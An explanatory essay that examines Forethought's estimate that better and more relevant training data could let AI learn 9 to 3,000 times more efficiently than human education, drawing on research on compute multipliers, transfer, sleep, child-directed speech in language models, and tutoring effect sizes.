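# Better training data as a source of learning efficiency beyond human education

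## The estimate and what its multipliers mean

Learning efficiency is the amount of capability a learner gains per unit of computation used for learning. In machine learning the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The developer of a large language model, an AI system that learns by predicting text, can count the FLOP used in training and then test what the model can do. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP can still differ greatly in ability because one had better algorithms or better training data. Researchers often group algorithms and data together as "software" to distinguish them from computation.

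If we express the brain's activity in FLOP, we can treat a person's education as a training run that uses compute and produces skills. People learn from whatever they encounter in life, school and work, whereas an AI developer can remove documents irrelevant to the desired skill, correct mistakes, rewrite unclear explanations and put the material in a sensible order. If better data makes learning much more efficient, AI could eventually learn more per FLOP than any person does, even with a learning algorithm no better than the brain's.

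The best-known estimate of how much better training data could improve learning efficiency comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 Forethought forecast by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They guess that more relevant data would let AI exceed human learning efficiency by a factor of 3 to 10, and that better data would add a further factor of 3 to 300. Together, these give a factor of 9 to 3,000.

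Factors this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 1,000 is 3 OOMs and 3,000 is about 3.5. Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their OOMs.

### Why the distance to the limits matters

Davidson and Houlden ask what happens once AI systems can do all the research that improves AI. They define this as the point when an AI company could replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, better AI can do more research, which can produce better software, which can make the AI better again, all on the same chips. Forecasters call a burst of fast progress from this loop a software intelligence explosion.

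The loop has to stop somewhere, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. The authors use "effective limits" to mean the point beyond which better software can no longer raise capability on fixed hardware. The distance to that point is one of three main inputs to their model.

It works through a second input, the returns to research, written *r*: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1, and more time when it is below 1. Forethought starts *r* at a median of 1.2 and assumes that it falls in a straight line as software improves (counting in OOMs), reaching zero at the effective limits. Starting from 1.2, *r* drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limits. Forethought's range puts the limits 6 to 16 OOMs away, so acceleration stops after 1 OOM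 of improvement at the low end and about 2.7 at the high end.

To convert OOMs into time, they use effective compute, the amount of computation used multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. They assume it has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each OOM of room counts as one year of progress at that pace. Their main estimate is a probability of about 60 percent that the loop compresses more than three years of such progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it compresses more than ten years into the same time.

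The distance to the limits mainly affects the estimated chance of ten years of progress in one. Davidson later reran the model after raising the most that AI could gain beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose from around 15% to roughly 25%. So doubting that better data can help much is a reason to discount the most dramatic scenarios, but much less of a reason to discount the milder ones.

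### The calculation

The estimate starts with the computation the brain performs in a human lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes the brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) for 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds, which gives 1e24 FLOP.

The estimate assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 1e28 FLOP to train and, once running, is as useful per FLOP as a human expert. Its training would then use 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to reach the same ability, making it 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less efficient. Because the figures for training and for the brain are both uncertain, the estimate is given as a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

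The brain is not the limit of efficiency either. The rest of the calculation lists ways to do better than human learning, each with a guessed range.

| Source of gain over human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
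| Building in the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Sum | | 4 to 14 |

The biggest row rests on a separate claim, that the brain sees too little data for its number of synapses. Davidson and Houlden thought a total of 14 OOMs was extremely high and suspected some double counting between rows, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between early AI and human learning gives the 6 to 16 OOMs used in the model.

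Two rows concern what is in the data. One is relevance, estimated at "at least 3-10X". The example is a human expert in machine learning, who spends at most 8 hours a day on focused learning relevant to AI research, and plausibly much less after subtracting time spent on poetry and history. According to a footnote, the 3 comes from comparing an AI that could study for 24 hours a day with a person who studies for 8. By the same calculation, a factor of 10 corresponds to about 2 hours and 24 minutes of useful study a day. The 1e24 FLOP covers every second of those 30 years, including sleep and play, so the calculation assumes that the brain's activity outside study hours contributes nothing to the expertise. "At least" leaves the top of the range open, although the sum of 14 treats 10 as the maximum.

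For quality, the estimate is "at least 3X and plausibly 300X". The reasoning is that even relevant material is presented to people far less well than it could be. People learn a subject much more efficiently when an outstanding communicator works hard to organise and present it, and AI could curate still better datasets, including demonstrations of superhuman performance. Neither end of the range comes from a calculation like the division of 24 hours by 8.

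Multiplying the two data rows gives 3 × 3 = 9, or 0.95 OOMs, at the low end and 10 × 300 = 3,000, or 3.48 OOMs, at the high end. Rounded to 1 and 3.5, they make up a quarter of the full list's total at both ends (1 out of 4, and 3.5 out of 14). In the model, 1 to 3.5 OOMs is one to three and a half years of progress at the recent pace. The authors cut the total to 10 but did not divide the cut among the rows, so its effect on the data rows is unclear. If every row shrank in proportion, the high end of the data contribution would fall to 2.5 OOMs, or a factor of about 300 instead of 3,000.

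Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, gives a shorter version of the same reasoning. It starts from a future model trained with 1e29 FLOP, which puts the model 5 OOMs behind human learning. It then adds the 4 to 10 OOMs from Davidson and Houlden's list, for a total with a midpoint of about 12. Readers of the original text debated a total of 13, so the figure has already changed once. The note lists relevance and quality among the sources of gain but doesn't give a separate number for either.

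### What a compute multiplier measures

Each entry in the list is a compute multiplier, which is the computation the baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the computation the improved method needs to reach it. On a graph with training computation along the bottom, marked in OOMs, and test score up the side, models of increasing size trained on ordinary data trace a rising curve. Models trained on better data trace a second curve to the left of it, because they need less computation to reach each score. The horizontal gap between the two curves is the compute multiplier. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses this graph to define software progress in general.

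For example, suppose that models trained on ordinary data score 50 points at 1e21 FLOP and gain 10 points with each further OOM of compute. Better data raises the score at 1e21 FLOP to 60. The baseline needs 1e22 FLOP to reach 60, so the multiplier is 10. At larger scales, the multiplier depends on how quickly the score rises with compute when models train on the better data. The table shows three possibilities, with the score first and the multiplier in brackets.

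| Training computation (FLOP) | Ordinary data | Better data, 8 points per OOM | Better data, 10 points per OOM | Better data, 12 points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 50 | 60 (10×) | 60 (10×) | 60 (10×) |
| 1e22 | 60 | 68 (6.3×) | 70 (10×) | 72 (16×) |
| 1e24 | 80 | 84 (2.5×) | 90 (10×) | 96 (40×) |
| 1e26 | 100 | 100 (1×) | 110 (10×) | 120 (100×) |

A researcher who tested only at 1e21 FLOP could not tell the three cases apart. At 1e26 FLOP, the better data gives no improvement in one case and a 100-fold improvement in another.

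Real curves do diverge like this. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at 3e16. Extending the lines to 1e23 FLOP gives more than 20,000 times, but that is about five OOMs beyond the largest experiments, and the essay's author is wary of the extrapolation. These experiments changed the algorithm, not the data. The gain from better data could also grow with scale, or it could shrink, and only tests at several scales can show which.

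Divergence also means that the multiplier depends on whether one reads the graph upwards, at fixed computation, or downwards, at a fixed score. In the last column at 1e22 FLOP, reading upwards, better data yields 72 points, which the baseline would need 16 times as much computation to match. Reading downwards, better data reaches the baseline's score of 60 with a tenth of the computation. Forethought means the upward reading, more capability from the same computation. Davidson and Houlden think the downward limits could be much closer, because training requires some minimum amount of computation. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network.

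An experiment that reports how much computation better data saved at a fixed score therefore measures something slightly different from what the estimate needs. The historical evidence has the same mismatch. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch AI's findings as a reason to be sceptical of their own range. Epoch AI found a gain of 2 OOMs in three years in the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's level, and no example of a much bigger gain over any period. A reader pointed out that this is a downward measurement, where one would expect less room for gains. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument against a large upper bound, and said he knew of no upward measurements.

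The multiplier also depends on the test. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, without a matching improvement in ordinary use. A dataset full of exam-style questions and answers will raise exam scores but may do little for a model's ability to run a research project. The same data could therefore have a multiplier of 10 on one test and 2 on another.

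The multiplier also depends on whose computation is counted. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger BERT model for about 3 percent of the training computation, a multiplier of more than 30 if the computation that went into BERT is left out. Epoch AI notes that if the largest model anyone has trained took 1e25 FLOP, distillation reduces the computation needed for existing capabilities but does not make higher ones possible at 1e25 FLOP. Such a gain counts for little under Davidson and Houlden's upward definition.

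### The baseline is human education

The largest difficulty in using experiments to check the estimate is the baseline. Studies of training data for language models mostly measure gains over web text: pages that a program has collected from the internet, sometimes with light cleaning. The estimate needs gains over the experience that a human expert learned from. These are different starting points, and one can convert between them only by knowing how they compare with each other:

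gain over human education = gain over web text ÷ (how much better human education is than web text)

Suppose a study finds a multiplier of 10 for carefully chosen text over raw web text. If ordinary schooling is worth a factor of 5 over raw web text for the same learner, only a factor of 2 counts towards the estimate. If schooling and raw web text are equally good, the whole 10 counts. If human experience is three times worse than web text, because so many of its hours are idle, the true figure is 30. Davidson and Houlden give no value for how human experience compares with web text, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure this directly, because no one can train the same learner on both a human childhood and a web crawl.

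Much of the gain from cleaning web text may already be counted elsewhere in the estimate. The first AI to automate AI research starts 2 to 6 OOMs behind humans in learning efficiency, and part of that deficit may come from training on worse material than people get. Removing spam and duplicate pages could be closing that gap, which the estimate counts separately. By the time such an AI exists, its makers will also have used every data technique then known. An Epoch AI essay reports Beren Millidge's argument that most recent software progress came from better data, as developers moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. The essay's author finds this plausible but isn't sure the numbers add up. If Millidge is right, better data has a strong record of improving efficiency, but developers have already used up some of the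 available gains.

The learner also differs between the two baselines. According to the essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language (a token is usually a word or part of one), and deaf people who rely on sign language and reading become fully general intelligences on far less. These token counts reveal little about how much computation a brain uses, so they don't measure learning efficiency in the sense used here. But they suggest that a good enough learner can learn a great deal from ordinary, messy experience. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on this point, arguing that an AI with a learning algorithm as data-efficient as a person's could also learn from messy data.

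This is a problem for the simple multiplication in the estimate. Clean, repetitive, well-ordered text may help a weak learner more than a strong one, because the weak learner cannot cope with anything else, while the strong one can pick out what matters by itself. Or a strong learner might gain more from excellent material, as a gifted student does from a good textbook. Either way, a multiplier measured on today's models may not apply to an AI that learns as well as a brain.

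### Where the numbers came from

Forethought warns in the paper's summary of "a fair amount of guesswork" and calls the distance to effective limits a massive remaining uncertainty. In the online discussion after publication, Davidson explained that he interviewed various people about ways in which learning could become more efficient than the brain's, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and then had others review the results. The first version gave a total of 4 to 12 OOMs for the list. A reader in the same discussion added up the rows and got 14, and Davidson corrected the total but left the final cap at 10.

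Another reader had a more basic objection. The paper's simulation, growth model and some 40 pages of explanation all rest on ranges for which this reader could find no argument. The reader asked why better data should be worth up to 300 times, rather than three thousand, three million or any other physically possible number. Known physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, hardly constrain the answer. The reader worried that people would take the model's formality as evidence about how far AI can go.

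Davidson conceded much of this. He said it was fair to conclude that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and to put more weight on very dramatic outcomes as a result. He also thought a week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially. But he disagreed that the paper contains no evidence on the size of the limits. He argued that readers can see roughly where the numbers for some rows come from, such as the one for relevance. For other rows he had only asked people with relevant expertise to guess, and he called those figures particularly untrustworthy, though still worth something. He did not say which group data quality belongs to, but given how the paper argues for it, it seems to be one of the guesses.

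In a third exchange, a reader suggested that much recent progress came from using up a stock of existing text, and asked how more AI researchers were supposed to find more of it. Davidson answered that not thinking carefully about data was among the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. He tentatively suggested that internet text is poorly suited to teaching real tasks, so a large supply of AI labour could create much better teaching material.

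The objection seems right that the top of the quality range, 300, has no empirical basis, though it gives no reason to think the figure is too high or too low. This matters because the spread between 3 and 300 accounts for 2 of the 2.5 OOMs of uncertainty in the data contribution, which ranges from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3,000. The low end is easier to defend, since a threefold gain is a modest claim about good teaching. Existing studies of how much faster people learn with good teaching, and existing experiments that train language models on better and worse text, could provide a basis for the estimate.

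### Four premises

With the numbers removed, the data part of the argument comes down to four claims:

1. Human experience is poor training data.
2. Better data teaches much more.
3. AI developers can obtain that data.
4. The gain lasts at high scale and high skill.

The relevance row depends mostly on the claim about human experience. If the hours away from the desk contribute nothing to expertise, the 24-over-8 calculation is about right. One reader of Forethought's earlier note doubted this, arguing that people spend a good part of their first decade building a general model of the world, and that evolution has heavily tuned at least the first couple of years of that process. A large improvement in schooling would then barely change the total amount of learning a person needs. Someone asked in reply whether learning from the age of five or six might still be orders of magnitude more efficient,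 even if learning in the early years is not. The disagreement is about how much of an expert's ability comes from the years and hours that the estimate leaves out.

The quality row's main claim is that better data teaches much more. Almost everyone would accept some version of this, if only from having had both good and bad teachers. The estimate depends on a strong version, in which the best possible material teaches tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary relevant material.

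Whether developers can obtain such data depends partly on supply. Forethought defines improving data quality as finding data that teaches the same skills as existing data but demonstrates them at a higher average level. Today developers can do this by drawing on what people already know or have made. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. The best data available from human experts and their work sets a human-quality ceiling. To exceed it, AI would have to construct the material itself, which Forethought expects to be harder but possible. Using AI to write, check and rewrite training data also takes computation. The August 2025 paper lists as a limitation that generating high-quality data may require a significant amount of computation that developers did not need in the past. An accurate multiplier has to include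 this computation, just as an accurate estimate of the efficiency gained from distillation has to include the computation used for the larger model.

The invented curves above matter most for the claim that the gain lasts. The estimate concerns systems trained with something like 1e28 FLOP and working at or beyond the level of top researchers. A data improvement worth a factor of 10 for a small model on a school-level test may be worth nothing for those systems if the curves converge, or much more than a factor of 10 if they spread apart.

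## How relevant, clean and ordered human experience is

Human experience could be poor training data for three reasons. Much of it may be irrelevant to the skill being learned, the useful part may be unclear or wrong, and all of it may arrive in an unhelpful order. Davidson and Houlden classify the first problem as one of relevance and the other two as problems of quality.

### What the other hours are worth

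The relevance figure of 3 to 10 comes from dividing 24 hours by the time a person spends on focused study each day, which Forethought puts at 8 hours at most. Eight hours is a generous average over 30 years. Someone who studies 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year between the ages of 18 and 30 studies for 24,000 hours, about 9 percent of the 263,000 hours in 30 years. The upper figure of 10 is therefore realistic as a count of hours, but it is doubtful that all the other hours teach nothing, as the calculation assumes.

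A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on this. Let *f* be the share of a person's time that is relevant. Let *t* be the value of an hour outside that share, as a fraction of the value of a relevant hour. An average hour of life is then worth *f* + *t*(1 − *f*) relevant hours, and a learner that spends every hour on relevant material does better by this factor:

gain = 1 / (*f* + *t*(1 − *f*))

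| Value of the other hours (*t*) | Gain if a third of the time is relevant | Gain if a tenth of the time is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

A small *t* lowers the gain most for people who study little. If the other hours are worth a tenth as much as study, the gain falls from 3 to 2.5 in the middle column but from 10 to 5.3 in the right-hand one. The gain can't exceed 1/*t* however little a person studies, so if *t* is 0.2, relevance is worth at most a factor of 5.

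The model assumes that extra relevant hours teach as much as the existing ones, although a learner may run short of fresh material or benefit from variety. It also treats hours as interchangeable, although some kinds of learning are impossible without others.

### Transfer between skills

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for the effect that learning one skill has on another. Near transfer happens between similar skills, as when analytic geometry helps a student with calculus. Far transfer would happen between skills with little in common, such as Latin grammar and calculus. The hours a machine learning expert spent studying poetry and history would count as training for their research only through far transfer.

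Much of the evidence on far transfer comes from trials of cognitive training, in which participants practise memory tasks, chess, music or video games and researchers test whether they get better at anything else. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses, each of which had pooled many such trials. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

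Training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.19 after researchers excluded trials in which the comparison group did no activity and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Across all the kinds of training studied, the effect on skills unlike those trained fell from 0.12 to zero after the same corrections.

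Chess masters and expert musicians seem to be more intelligent than average, as Sala and Gobet (2017) note in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*. But this could be because able people are more likely to excel at chess and music. The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?*, a reply to a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, argues that they did not separate near from far transfer consistently, and finds a significant effect in the same data.

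For hours of chess or poetry, then, *t* looks close to zero, as Forethought assumes. But these trials can't settle the value of *t* for a whole life, because the participants already had a language and years of ordinary experience. The trials tested only what a short course of training added to that background. Someone without it, who had never learned to speak or count, could not learn machine learning from a textbook, however many hours they spent on it.

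### Sleep and rest

The brain seems to keep processing the day's experience during sleep, which takes up about a third of a life. According to one theory, the hippocampus, a brain region that stores new memories quickly, replays them during deep sleep, which strengthens them and connects them to older knowledge elsewhere in the brain. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* cites experiments in which prompting the brain to reactivate memories improved them and disrupting activity linked to replay impaired them.

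*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined studies in which people lost at least one full night of sleep. Losing the night after learning reduced memory for the material by 0.28 standard deviations, and losing the night before reduced it by 0.62. Both figures may be too high, because the analysis showed signs of publication bias and most of the studies had little statistical power. The effect of losing sleep after learning was also larger when people took the test without a recovery night, so tiredness during the test may explain part of it.

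Comparing a normal night with a normal day avoids the problem of exhausted participants. In *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?*, Guttesen, Harrington and colleagues (2025) had people learn word pairs, then tested them before and after 12 hours that included either a night's sleep or a day awake. Those who slept remembered more of the pairs but were no better at learning a new set afterwards. Their better memory might not come from learning during sleep. *Memory for Semantically Related and Unrelated Declarative Information* describes a long debate over whether sleep actively strengthens memories or mostly shields them from interference by new experience.

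The two explanations affect the estimate differently. If the brain replays the day's lessons at night, sleep is part of studying, much as a second pass through a dataset is part of training a model. An AI might then have to use computation for something similar. If sleep only protects memories or restores the brain's capacity to learn, an AI can do without it. But Davidson and Houlden's list already has a row for freedom from the brain's physical constraints, and this saving arguably belongs there, so including it under relevance too would count it twice.

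Suppose sleep does contribute to learning and works equally on everything from the previous day. If a person studies for 8 of 16 waking hours, half of the night also counts as study, which makes 12 hours in 24 and reduces the gain from relevance from 3 to 2. For a person who studies 2 hours and 24 minutes a day, the gain drops from 10 to 6.7.

Quiet rest while awake may also help memory a little. Humiston, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Resting States and Memory Consolidation*, pooled ten studies of people who rested with their eyes closed after learning, and found a benefit of 0.38 standard deviations for verbal memory. When they tried to replicate an earlier result, they found no significant effect. Parra, Zhang and Radvansky (2026), in *Should we all just take 10?*, pooled 142 effects from 51 studies and found that the benefit was weaker in younger adults than in older ones, so it may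 be small for most students.

### The first years of life

Early childhood is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than sleep. The first decade is a third of 30 years, so if all of it counted as relevant, because children spend it building a general model of the world, the gain could not exceed 3. If only the first three years counted, together with the 9 percent of the time spent on study in the example above, the gain would be about 5.

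Models trained on ordinary infant experience provide some evidence that it teaches widely useful things. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on recordings from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 31 months, using a generic learning algorithm that needs no human labels. The models could then learn to recognise kinds of action from a few labelled examples. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a single child, and it learned to connect words with objects. *EgoBabyVLM* adds that doubts remain about how robust and general such learning is.

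These experiments show that a child's unplanned days contain material that a learner can extract reusable knowledge from. They don't show how much an hour of that material is worth to a future AI researcher compared with an hour of study, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this. A gain of 10 requires both that relevant study takes up no more than a tenth of a life and that everything else contributes nothing. If sleep is divided between study and other activities in proportion to the waking hours each takes up, the range of 3 to 10 becomes 2 to 6.7. If an hour of those other activities is also worth a tenth as much as an hour of study, the range falls to 1.8 to 4.3, but the tenth is a guess. A factor of about 2 to 7 for relevance therefore seems easier to defend than 3 to 10.

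### Haphazard or already curated?

Even the useful hours of everyday experience seem badly prepared for a learner. Nobody corrects the mistakes, removes the repetition or makes sure that explanations come before they are needed. For example, the experiments below use CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and the people around them. Its utterances average about four words and include hesitations and occasional text garbled in transcription. Adult work can be just as inefficient. A researcher may spend a week finding a programming error and learn one small lesson from it.

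But people also do a lot to prepare experience for one another. Caregivers use simpler sentences, more repetition and a smaller vocabulary with young children than with adults. *BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reviews evidence that this child-directed speech helps. In one study, 48 four-month-old infants preferred it to speech addressed to adults. Other work found that infants are better at splitting speech into its separate parts when it is child-directed.

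The best input may also change with age. A study that followed 50 parent-child pairs found that children's vocabulary later grew faster if their parents used more sophisticated words and told more stories. These parents may differ from others in many ways, so the link need not be causal. There is stronger evidence that programmes to improve how caregivers talk help children learn language, which suggests that the quality of speech matters and that ordinary speech can be improved.

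Infants also get an orderly series of visual experiences without anyone planning it. At first their eyesight is blurred and nearly colourless, and they can't move around. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes recordings, made with the psychologist Linda Smith, from lightweight cameras worn on infants' heads. Over the first year, their view shifts from long stretches of stable scenes to scenes full of objects and action, as they learn to sit, reach and crawl.

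Children also choose some of their own material. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) found that infants get more varied views of the objects they attend to than their parents do. Some developmental psychologists argue that curiosity draws children towards things that are neither too easy nor too hard. If so, children do some of the selection that an AI developer would do by filtering a dataset.

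Schooling is the most deliberately prepared part of human experience. A syllabus puts arithmetic before algebra, textbook authors edit their explanations, and teachers correct errors. An expert's relevant hours include many years of schooling, so they probably contain much better material than a person's average experience. This affects the quality estimate because Davidson and Houlden apply the factor of 3 to 300 to material that is already relevant.

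### Models trained on what children hear

If children's input were unusually good, it should also help an artificial learner. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on five sources of text, about 29 million words each:

- CHILDES, in which about 90 percent of the material is for children aged 2 to 5
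- TinyDialogues, a set of conversations that GPT-4 wrote about children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15
- Wikipedia, including its simplified-English edition
- subtitles from films and television
- a mixture from the BabyLM contests that approximates the language a 10-year-old has received

They trained versions of GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word, and RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Each version had about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards.

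One test, Zorro, checks whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50 percent. The other measures how well a model's similarity scores for word meanings correlate with human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, word meaning | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
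| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Real speech to children (CHILDES) came last or nearly last on every measure. Feng and colleagues conclude that children's input is not uniquely valuable, and that children probably need so little language because they have a better learning algorithm. This supports the premise that human experience is ordinary data at best, but it doesn't show that the experience is worse by a large factor. GPT-2 learned grammar about as well from CHILDES as from Wikipedia, and better sources improved its score by less than 5 points. The experiment also used only one amount of text, so we can't estimate how many more words of CHILDES a model would need to catch up, which we would need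 to know to calculate a compute multiplier.

Replacing the real conversations in CHILDES with the cleaner ones GPT-4 wrote for TinyDialogues made almost no difference to GPT-2's grammar score but raised RoBERTa's by 20 points. RoBERTa scored barely above chance when trained on CHILDES, so it seems to have been the weaker learner at this scale. This fits the worry that clean data helps weak learners more than strong ones. The evidence is thin, though. RoBERTa's scores are averages of only two training runs, and TinyDialogues also covers a wider range of ages than CHILDES. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train GPT-4.

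Zorro is built for child-directed language, so CHILDES is the most relevant source on the list. GPT-2 learned the same grammar equally well from Wikipedia, and did better with the mixture. For basic grammar, the value of seemingly irrelevant text was therefore close to 1. This is near transfer, because English grammar is much the same everywhere, and knowledge of a specialised field would surely transfer less. Still, the result shows that a model can learn part of a skill from text on a different subject.

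By contrast, *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) reports that Huebner and colleagues' (2021) earlier model, BabyBERTa, needed less data than RoBERTa to reach similar or better grammar on Zorro. Huebner and colleagues suggested that child-directed speech teaches sentence structure better than Wikipedia does. *SLABERT* questions whether it is fair to compare conversations with children to scripted adult language, since the advantage might come from conversation itself. That objection applies less to the newer experiment because its subtitles and TinyDialogues are also conversational.

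A transcript also leaves out much of a child's experience. Children hear words while looking at the things the words refer to, and adults respond to what the children say. Feng and colleagues suggest that these interactions may help explain children's efficiency. A model trained on the transcript gets none of this, so its scores may understate how good the original experience was.

### Whether the natural order helps

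The idea that language learners benefit from starting with simple material is old. Newport (1988) and Elman (1993) proposed that "starting small" makes language learning more efficient. Children seem to experience such a progression, from short phrases to long conversations.

Feng and colleagues tested this progression by dividing the conversations into groups and training GPT-2 repeatedly on each group before moving to the next. On CHILDES, going from younger to older children gave a grammar score of 75.6 percent, compared with 77.6 percent in reverse order and 76.9 percent in random order. On TinyDialogues, the scores for the same three orders were 78.2, 77.7 and 79.5 percent. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, and the scores for word meaning hardly changed. RoBERTa did not learn properly under this procedure, so its results can't show whether order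 matters.

Order within a conversation mattered a little more. When the researchers shuffled the utterances in each CHILDES conversation, the grammar score fell by 1 point for GPT-2 and by 2.4 points for RoBERTa, and knowledge of word meaning declined more. Shuffling TinyDialogues had little or no effect. The order of the short turns in real conversation seems to carry information, so a developer who split the conversation into separate sentences would lose some of its value.

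Results differ for vision. Most computer vision models learn from images taken by adults, and *The BabyView dataset* (2024) notes that an infant's view is dramatically different. For *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues grouped video from infants' head cameras by age, then trained several kinds of model on it in different orders. Models that started with the youngest infants' video did best on later tests. Further experiments traced the benefit to the slowness and simplicity of what young infants see.

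More recent work extends the idea from the order of scenes to the development of eyesight. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a training method that starts with a staged "visual diet" modelled on infants' early vision, then switches to standard training while keeping the video in its natural sequence. Models trained this way recognised objects and judged depth better than models given only standard training. The advantage held for head-camera recordings of infants and for kinds of images that differed from the training data. The BabyView collection, which holds more than 800 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, now gives researchers more material for such tests.

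Order made no clear difference on CHILDES, which covers a narrow range of ages, or on TinyDialogues, which runs from age 2 to 15. So the difference between vision and language may not arise just because the early and late conversations in CHILDES are too similar for order to matter. A slow, simple start may help a model learn basic features of the visual world that have no equivalent in text. The learners and tests also differ too much for a direct comparison.

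The video experiments count against the claim that human experience comes in a poor order, at least for the first year of life. Infants already get the slow, simple start that helped the models, so copying it would only help an AI match people. To exceed human learning efficiency through ordering, developers would need an order better than the natural one, and none of these experiments was designed to find one.

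## How much faster people learn from better teaching

The argument for a quality factor of 3 to 300 begins with Forethought's remark that people learn much more efficiently from an outstanding communicator. Education researchers have run hundreds of trials that bear on this. These trials are especially useful here because they compare better teaching with ordinary human education. The estimate uses the same baseline, so the results don't need to be converted, as results measured against web text would.

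### From test scores to time

Trials in education usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations lifts an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and an effect of 1 lifts the pupil to the 84th.

The estimate concerns efficiency, so these effects have to become amounts of time. Suppose pupils normally gain *g* standard deviations in a school year, and better teaching over that year adds a further *d*. The better-taught pupils have gained *g* + *d*, and at the normal pace that would take them this long:

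years of normal progress = (*g* + *d*) / *g* = 1 + *d*/*g*

| Extra effect (*d*) | *g* = 1 | *g* = 0.4 | *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The same effect of 0.4 therefore means learning 1.4 times as fast for one group of pupils and twice as fast for another. Both values of *g* are realistic. *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions* uses seven national tests and finds that yearly gains are large in the first years of school and then shrink steadily. Researchers at the University at Buffalo proposed measuring effects in school years to account for this.

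Specialists still distrust converting effect sizes into years of learning. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) gives the example of an effect of 0.13 presented as 1.22 years of learning in one year, which implies a *g* of about 0.6, and warns that the metric has major flaws. NWEA's *Learning during COVID-19* notes that small changes in the benchmark for "typical" learning change the result a lot. The formula also gives huge multipliers where ordinary teaching achieves almost nothing, because *g* is then close to zero. And because it counts calendar years, a programme that simply adds lessons appears to make learning more efficient.

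### The two sigma claim

The most famous result in this field is an effect of 2 standard deviations, or "two sigma", from one-to-one tutoring. *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984) based this figure on experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to one of three conditions and taught them probability or cartography for 11 periods over three weeks.

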